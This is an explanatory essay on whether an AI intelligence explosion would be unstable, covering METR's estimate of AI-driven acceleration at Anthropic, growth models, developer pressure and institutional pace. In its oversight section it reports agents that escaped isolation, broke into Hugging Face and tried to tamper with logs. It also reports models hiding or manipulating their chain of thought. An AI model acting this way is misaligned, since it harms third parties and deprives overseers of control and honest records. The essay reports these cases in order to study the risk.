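# Would an intelligence explosion be a period of extreme instability, and how does pressure on developers shape safety?

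## What an intelligence explosion is, and what instability would mean

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of AI research that years of AI progress fit into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it roughly this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Whether such a period would be unstable depends as much on institutions as on the AI systems themselves. How AI companies change their safety work when they expect a rival to overtake them is a separate question, which arises whether or not an explosion happens.

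### From a 1965 paper to company plans

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" and the argument for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that building the first such machine would depend on a better understanding of the human brain. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

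For decades the idea stayed theoretical. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, recast it as a question about returns, asking whether a system that uses its abilities to improve those abilities gains more from each round than from the one before. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses that term very broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. So a company can truthfully report recursive self-improvement even when there is no sign of an intelligence explosion.

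Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the theory into a dated forecast in his 2024 essay series, whose chapter on the subject is Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers by about the end of 2027, and then to squeeze a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He called the period that would follow "volatile, tense, dangerous", as if the crises of the twentieth century had arrived within a few years, with "extremely scarce time to make the right decisions". (He opens the chapter with Good's passage and stops the quotation just before the condition about docility.)

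The idea then became a work plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the halfway mark, an "automated research intern" that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including some tasks that would take a skilled human several days. The company kept the 2028 date but wrote that it does not yet know how to get all the way to full self-improvement safely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the odds above 60% that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

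Company insiders have reasons to promote their technology, and there is less agreement outside the companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the people at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards concern, since the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of the 25 by searching for papers on self-improvement. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. CSET noted that the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle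 the disagreement, and an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand.

### How AI research is done, and what copying changes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Almost all of this happens on a computer and requires no physical lab work, which is one reason to expect companies to automate AI research before, say, biology.

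The costly physical input to AI development is compute, the stock of specialised chips. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone trains a model with it. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models, extrapolate the results to large ones, and save the big training runs, which can last three months or more, for the most promising combinations of ideas.

Suppose that one AI system can do a researcher's job. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, while a company can run as many copies of the system as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, currently employ thousands. The estimate rests on two figures. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day,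 and models produced about 500,000 tokens on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

The copies would also improve. If they find a more efficient way to run or train models, the company can deploy the improved version almost at once, and the workforce grows again on the same chips. A software intelligence explosion is one driven entirely by better algorithms on existing hardware. Hardware improvements feed back into the process more slowly, because new chips and data centres take years to build.

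Twenty million researchers would not make research thousands of times faster, though. Aschenbrenner, who expects an intelligence explosion, assumed something like a million-fold increase in research effort but claimed only a tenfold speed-up, because the copies would all need the same chips to run their experiments. He also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to frontier progress, apparently because they lack compute, so it is unclear why more researchers would help. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other things and lacked the companies' inside knowledge. His reply weakens the comparison but leaves open how much compute the copies would need.

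AI progress could also slow because good ideas get harder to find, training data can run short, and some tasks may be hard to automate. At Anthropic, human review of code already became the bottleneck when AI began writing most of the company's code. This affects safety as well as speed, since the quickest way to clear a backlog of reviews is to review less. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once humans are the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

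### Time, power and oversight

Extreme instability is a state in which large, hard-to-reverse changes come faster than the people responsible can notice them, decide how to respond and make corrections. Fast change alone does not make a period unstable. Three tests make this definition concrete, and a period of rapid progress could fail one and pass the others.

The test of time is whether decisions are needed faster than institutions can make them. If AI progress ran at ten times its present speed, a year's worth would take about five weeks, and a legislature that needed a year to pass a law would be regulating technology that was ten years out of date at today's pace. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Stability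 depends on how far the response lags behind the threat, which differs by field. In computer security, attack and defence can both run at machine speed. AI might also speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and inject them one person at a time.

The balance of power is unstable if small leads turn into large ones. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both speed up tenfold. The follower is still six months behind, but six months now brings as much progress as five years did before. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the extreme case, the lead becomes decisive, meaning that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Aschenbrenner's argument about rivalry between nations starts from this possibility.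 Power can also shift within a country. Courts, legislatures and company boards restrain the powerful partly because the powerful need many people to cooperate with them, and a government that has automated its key functions needs fewer people.

The test of oversight is whether people still understand and check what developers are building, which is a modern form of Good's forgotten condition. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes one way this is already getting harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out before they answer, and it tries not to train on that text directly, so that the models have less incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because the models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing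 any of it down.

An incident in the summer of 2026 illustrates what weak oversight allows. OpenAI set about 1,200 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to work on security tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. OpenAI's staff could still investigate and change course afterwards. The oversight test is whether staff could still do this when AI systems do most of the research and few humans know how the latest model was made.

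Chan and colleagues also give reasons why a fast period might pass all three tests. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would leave society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take as long as before, so rapid progress inside a data centre might reach the rest of the world slowly. The same automated researchers could also work on safety. And if new capabilities spread quickly to many companies and countries, no one would necessarily gain a decisive lead. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, but they show that an argument for an intelligence explosion does not by itself establish that the period would be unstable.

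Pressure on developers can also make AI less safe without an intelligence explosion. A company that drops a week of testing because a competitor is about to release a model makes its product less safe, even if AI is progressing at an ordinary pace. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, argues that smarter-than-human AI could be catastrophic with or without rapid self-improvement, and that companies will feel great pressure to deploy whatever raises profits. An explosion would make that pressure worse by leaving less time for every check.

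### What presses on developers, and what safety work consists of

Racing means choosing speed over safety because a rival might otherwise get there first. Developers can do this without being reckless. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". In the same essay he says he does not think that greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for the research community to do collectively. Both statements can be sincere. Pressure from rivals is hard to deal with because each company can prefer a slower race and still see no gain in slowing down alone. Pachocki also gives a motive that sounds more like safety, which is that the world will need powerful, well-behaved AI to defend it against powerful AI that behaves badly.

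Developers also face pressure from investors. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key to raising it is showing revenue growth. The interviewees expected investors to push companies to release their best models, but competition to push them to keep those models for their own research. Neither option is obviously safer, because some people will misuse a released model, while outsiders can't scrutinize a hidden one.

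Governments can push AI companies to move faster, but they also have the power to stop them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an essay in which Amodei suggested that AI that helps build smarter AI could give the United States a lasting advantage over China. A government that accepts this has a reason to hurry its companies. The possibility that governments would prevent companies from keeping AI that can do research to themselves came up in seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues.

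Another factor is the belief that little time is left, which can spread faster than the evidence for it. In early 2025 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano still thought a slow ramp-up was more likely than runaway self-improvement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. He concluded that developers should pause. Someone with the same timeline but less trust in competing developers might conclude that there is no time to pause, so the belief adds urgency without settling what to do.

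All this pressure affects several kinds of safety work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a pathogen, and for bad behaviour by the models themselves. They build safeguards, which include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what they do, running them on sealed-off computers and limiting who may use them. Most of the leading developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that specifies which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The most demanding work is making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers must give reasons for thinking that dangers are absent or under control, not just report that tests found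 none. This takes longer than testing and is easier to put off.

In August 2026, several of these parts worked together at OpenAI. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities as defined in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI confined the model to more secure computing environments. In the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The safeguard therefore slowed work on one model but hardly changed the total amount of training.

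## How fast AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR thinks that AI itself is now the main reason. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the estimate drew attention because most information about the technology and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves. At double the speed, a year's progress takes six months. This is still far short of an intelligence explosion, which would fit several years' progress into that time. The estimate nevertheless led some forecasters to expect an explosion in 2027, though that conclusion depends on several further inferences, some of them shaky.

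### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to estimate the acceleration factor, the current speed of capability progress divided by its speed before AI contributed much to AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

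The evidence that METR could publish comes largely from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, because models soon score close to 100% on it, so the index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that the model gets the question right is

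σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. Epoch AI finds the values that best match all the results at once, and the θ values become the scores. Such a scale has no natural unit like metres or seconds, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on what the analyst assumes about the tasks.

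Anthropic's version is probably weighted towards the abilities that matter most for AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear account of how it differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and AI agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch's depend mainly on mathematics.

On this index, Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So in one year the company made roughly as much progress as it would have made in two at the old pace. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption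 about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

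The newest unreleased models, however, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the public has never seen are on the same timeline as the rest. These internal models make it harder to believe that there was a single jump, with the model called Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

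Most of the METR team estimated a speedup of "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, a year's progress would take about nine months, a change existing institutions would barely notice, while at 3 it would take four months.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. This estimate is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

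The companies' own figures show that AI does a growing share of the work. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But these figures measure how much the companies use AI, which can grow much faster than the benefit they get from it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

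Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own.

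The redacted evidence was not conclusive, and METR writes that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations". Still, the assessment illustrates how oversight works at present. Anthropic invited METR to do it and gave more access than METR had expected, but the company decided what the public could read, and halfway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

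### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. She reads its results as showing that Anthropic has passed the formal threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety framework, and her calculation explains why she finds that so alarming.

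The calculation starts from "effective compute", which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the factor by which a team would have had to scale up its computing power to match a newer model with the older algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. Because gains from training compute and better algorithms multiply, their growth rates add.

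Suppose that algorithms used to supply half of all progress and training compute the other half. Training compute still grows at its old rate, so it still contributes 0.5. For total progress to double from 1 to 2, the contribution from algorithms must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which means they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

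Her next step allows for the chips that researchers need for their experiments, since AI has not given them more of these. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard tool in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

rate of discovery ∝ (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½.

If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour alone makes discovery only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). To make discovery two to three times as fast with the same compute, labour has to increase four to nine times.

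That would be enough when the acceleration begins. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by steadily hiring more people and buying more chips. Hiring still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost to keep progress at twice its former speed. Cotra guesses that after several months the boost must be about tenfold.

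She describes a tenfold speed-up as researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the building, thinking, reading, typing and talking ten times faster. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same through any amount of hiring.

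The logic is sound, but the calculation magnifies errors in its inputs. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is the right starting point, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of about 3 instead of 4 to 9. The equal weighting in the second step matters even more. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers must speed up about sixfold if labour's weight is 0.5, less than fourfold if it is 0.7, and more than twentyfold if it is 0.3. The calculation also requires that a point on Anthropic's index represent the same multiplication of effective compute at every level of the scale. This is hard to verify because, as METR notes, models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

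Cotra points out that her result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October, when they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This agreement offers little reassurance, because the staff figure was not measured. It comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

There is good reason to distrust such reports of speed-ups. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of how people use AI tools. A person who uses AI to finish a task in a tenth of the time may truthfully report a tenfold speed-up, even if the task would not have been worth doing without AI. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to the company's staff survey, partly because of the sample size and question framing.

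The same dispute arose earlier over Anthropic's Mythos model, which staff said made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter test: whether the company would be equally happy to have no AI if its employees instead did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings. It described a fourfold gain in this sense as very unlikely, and the LessWrong version gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55x.

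The amount of code that engineers produce is a less subjective measure, but it is also inconclusive. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold increase would imply if each line were as good as before. In all of his models, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast, but others at METR disagree. These estimates can differ because they cover different months and measure slightly different quantities. They suggest that researchers were working several times faster by the autumn, and tenfold is a reasonable but uncertain guess.

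### When the research workforce is itself software

So far humans have remained part of the process. Full automation would change the arithmetic, and a simple growth model shows how. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that a doubling lets the same chips do twice as much intellectual work, and let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of software is

g = k · L^λ · A^(−β).

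Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or wait for the same chips. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as a company can hire. Progress then settles at a steady rate, where growth in labour offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At that rate, λ × (growth of L) = β × g, so software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

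Once AI does all of the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. L becomes proportional to A, so the formula becomes g ∝ A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

Under this model, METR's doubling is also little evidence of what comes next, because a temporary boost would look the same for a while as the start of an explosion. Suppose AI speeds up researchers tenfold and then stops getting more helpful. Software growth jumps at first, but A^(−β) keeps shrinking, so growth drifts back towards its old rate. An explosion depends on whether AI's contribution keeps rising, and by how much.

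Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback with a single AI researcher that writes one paper per month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to eight months, at which point the model gives infinite progress. In reality, physical limits would stop the process earlier, though nobody knows how much earlier.

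The table shows how much r matters. It uses Forethought's assumption that software doubles in one month when full automation begins, with hardware held constant and no loss from researchers duplicating each other's work (λ = 1). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Total for a 32-fold gain, in days |
|---|---|---|
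| 0.5 | 30, 61, 122, 243, 487 | 943 |
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 |
| 2 | 30, 22, 15, 11, 8 | 86 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 |

Forethought estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, or twice a year. With r at 2, the second and third doublings together take 37 days, so a year's progress at the earlier pace would fit into that time. The next two doublings would take less than three weeks.

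Progress would be fast by ordinary standards even in the cases where it slows down. With r at 0.7, AI software would still improve 32-fold in ten months, starting from systems that can already do all AI research. For institutions that have to react within that year, the speed of progress when automation begins may matter more than whether r is above or below 1. The one-month estimate for the first doubling is a rough guess, and Forethought's range was a month or two. If the first doubling takes two months, every number in the table doubles.

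Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Forethought reports an Epoch estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with linear programming at 1.1 and data efficiency in reinforcement learning at 1.6. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by about 28% per year while the workforce grew by about 7%, which gives a very rough estimate of 4. Most of these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Allowing for both, Forethought's best guess was 1 to 4.

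Forethought then cut that guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all of the data come from decades when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment on. The corrected range has 1 near the middle, so the best available estimate does not show whether a software intelligence explosion would happen. Forethought nevertheless judged one "at least decently likely" if people did not step in to prevent it.

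### What could hold the loop back

The disagreement is mainly about the correction for computing power. If useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs, a fixed stock of chips limits how many can be run, however clever the researchers are. The Cobb–Douglas function that Cotra uses is optimistic here, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If labour can't replace compute, much as extra flour can't replace missing eggs in a recipe, then a fixed amount of compute limits progress no matter how much labour is added.

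Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If new algorithms let researchers train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also help predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop an experiment as soon as the result is clear. How well all this works depends on whether lessons from small models keep applying to large ones. METR's finding is mild evidence for the optimistic view, because a hard ceiling would have prevented progress from doubling, but it does not rule out a ceiling at three or five times the old speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious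 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted.

Training time also limits how fast AI can improve itself if each generation can build only a somewhat better successor and each successor takes months to train. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion more than prevent it, since developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times the effective compute.

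Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, agrees that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. One of his supporting points, when he published this in September, was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, which came less than six weeks later, counts against that point. It doesn't refute his main argument, since feedback can be strong enough to speed up research and still too weak to sustain itself.

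The measurements may also cover the wrong kind of work. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade, and developers can train their models directly on similar tasks. In April, Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found that progress had sped up on three, with a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before they answer). All three concentrate on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR's baseline begins before the first reasoning models, so part of what METR measured may be the same speedup that came with those models.

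Unlike a benchmark, much of AI research requires someone to decide which experiment is worth running and how to interpret an unexpected result. Researchers call this judgement taste, and it is hard to grade. Patel cites Ord's observation that AI has begun to automate mathematical proof while showing very little sign that it can ask powerful questions. Patel replies that AI research may not need much of that ability. While mathematicians want to understand, AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe works better, and they can often find out through persistent trial and error. A friend of his at an AI company believes that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, AI could make a lot of progress without good taste. That is plausible, but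 a well-chosen example from the past can't show how many remain.

### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's publication. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best humans working without AI.

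The team reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste as a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending the staff's own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The agreement between these methods counts for less because METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasts and several of the methods use its numbers. An observation that had a 4% probability under a model may mean that progress is fast or that the model is wrong. The team looked for the error and came to no firm conclusion.

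Others who took METR's findings seriously gave different dates, partly because they were forecasting different things. Christiano warned of a possible takeover by AI systems in the next six to twelve months, which involves loss of control as well as capability. Patel expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline.

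A superhuman AI researcher is also a narrower milestone than AI that can do every desk job, so a company could hand its research over to AI years before AI can do all the desk work of a good lawyer or head teacher. Lifland and colleagues forecast the broader milestone separately, as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their dates for the two milestones are so close together that they make sense only if automated research would quickly produce the remaining abilities.

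Naam thinks the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is too weak to cause a sudden explosion any time soon. He still expects very rapid progress, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He wrote before METR published its assessment, but anyone who moves from his view to a 2027 date because of that assessment is relying heavily on METR's judgement, and only METR and Anthropic have seen the best evidence for it.

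## Whether institutions could keep up with a century of change in a decade

Legislatures, courts and regulators work at the speed of the people in them, whichever forecast of automated AI research is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this pace would be dangerous even if developers built AI that does what they want. MacAskill is a philosopher, and the paper comes from Forethought, the research group that also studied whether automated AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion.

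The argument has four premises. AI systems will come to do most of the thinking in the world's research. That will squeeze about a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Because of the new technologies, people will face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. The institutions responsible for those decisions won't have sped up to match. Each premise needs its own defence, because someone could accept that AI will transform research and still doubt that the results would reach the world so quickly, or that governments would stay as slow as they are.

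### From automated research to a century in a decade

The first two premises rest on growth rates. Total human research effort grows by about 4% per year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the compute available for running AI models was growing 2.5-fold per year, while the compute needed to run a model of any given ability was falling about tenfold per year. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many AI workers each year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as human scientists do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

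They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress as a century at the old pace, because new ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, because experiments also need labs, equipment and time. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, research effort grows fivefold per year, or almost ten million-fold in a decade, which is far more than required. So the argument doesn't depend on a software intelligence explosion, which they consider roughly as likely as not.

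The allowance for physical experiments is the weakest step in the argument. It is a round number, and it may be that no amount of thinking can replace a missing lab result. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and put enormous effort into planning the most informative experiments. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still.

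That second reply supports the claim about progress but weakens the claim about decisions. For example, a century of progress in pure mathematics would give a health ministry few new decisions to make. Still, progress in some of the fields that could advance faster than others, such as computer security and the design of viruses, would cause trouble quickly.

### A 13-day crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took 13 days in 1962, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been given only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite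 different course, "filled with far more risks".

The problem with compressing a century of change into a decade is that technology would speed up while people still read, sleep, argue and learn at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration". If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and conversation, the same events would just happen faster. A better comparison is a century that takes its usual hundred years, but in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

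Institutions with fixed schedules have the same difficulty. At ten times the speed, a four-year presidential term covers forty years of change. A president who took office with the technology of 1925 would leave with that of 1965, including nuclear missiles, satellites and computers, with no presidential election in between. Short delays matter too. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have been one cause of the delay. At ten times the speed, 15 days bring as much change as five months do now.

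The Cuban missile crisis is not a fully convincing example of how faster change could outpace institutions. It lasted 13 days partly because ships take days to cross an ocean and crews take days to get missiles ready. Better AI would not make ships ten times faster, so a similar crisis might last about as long.

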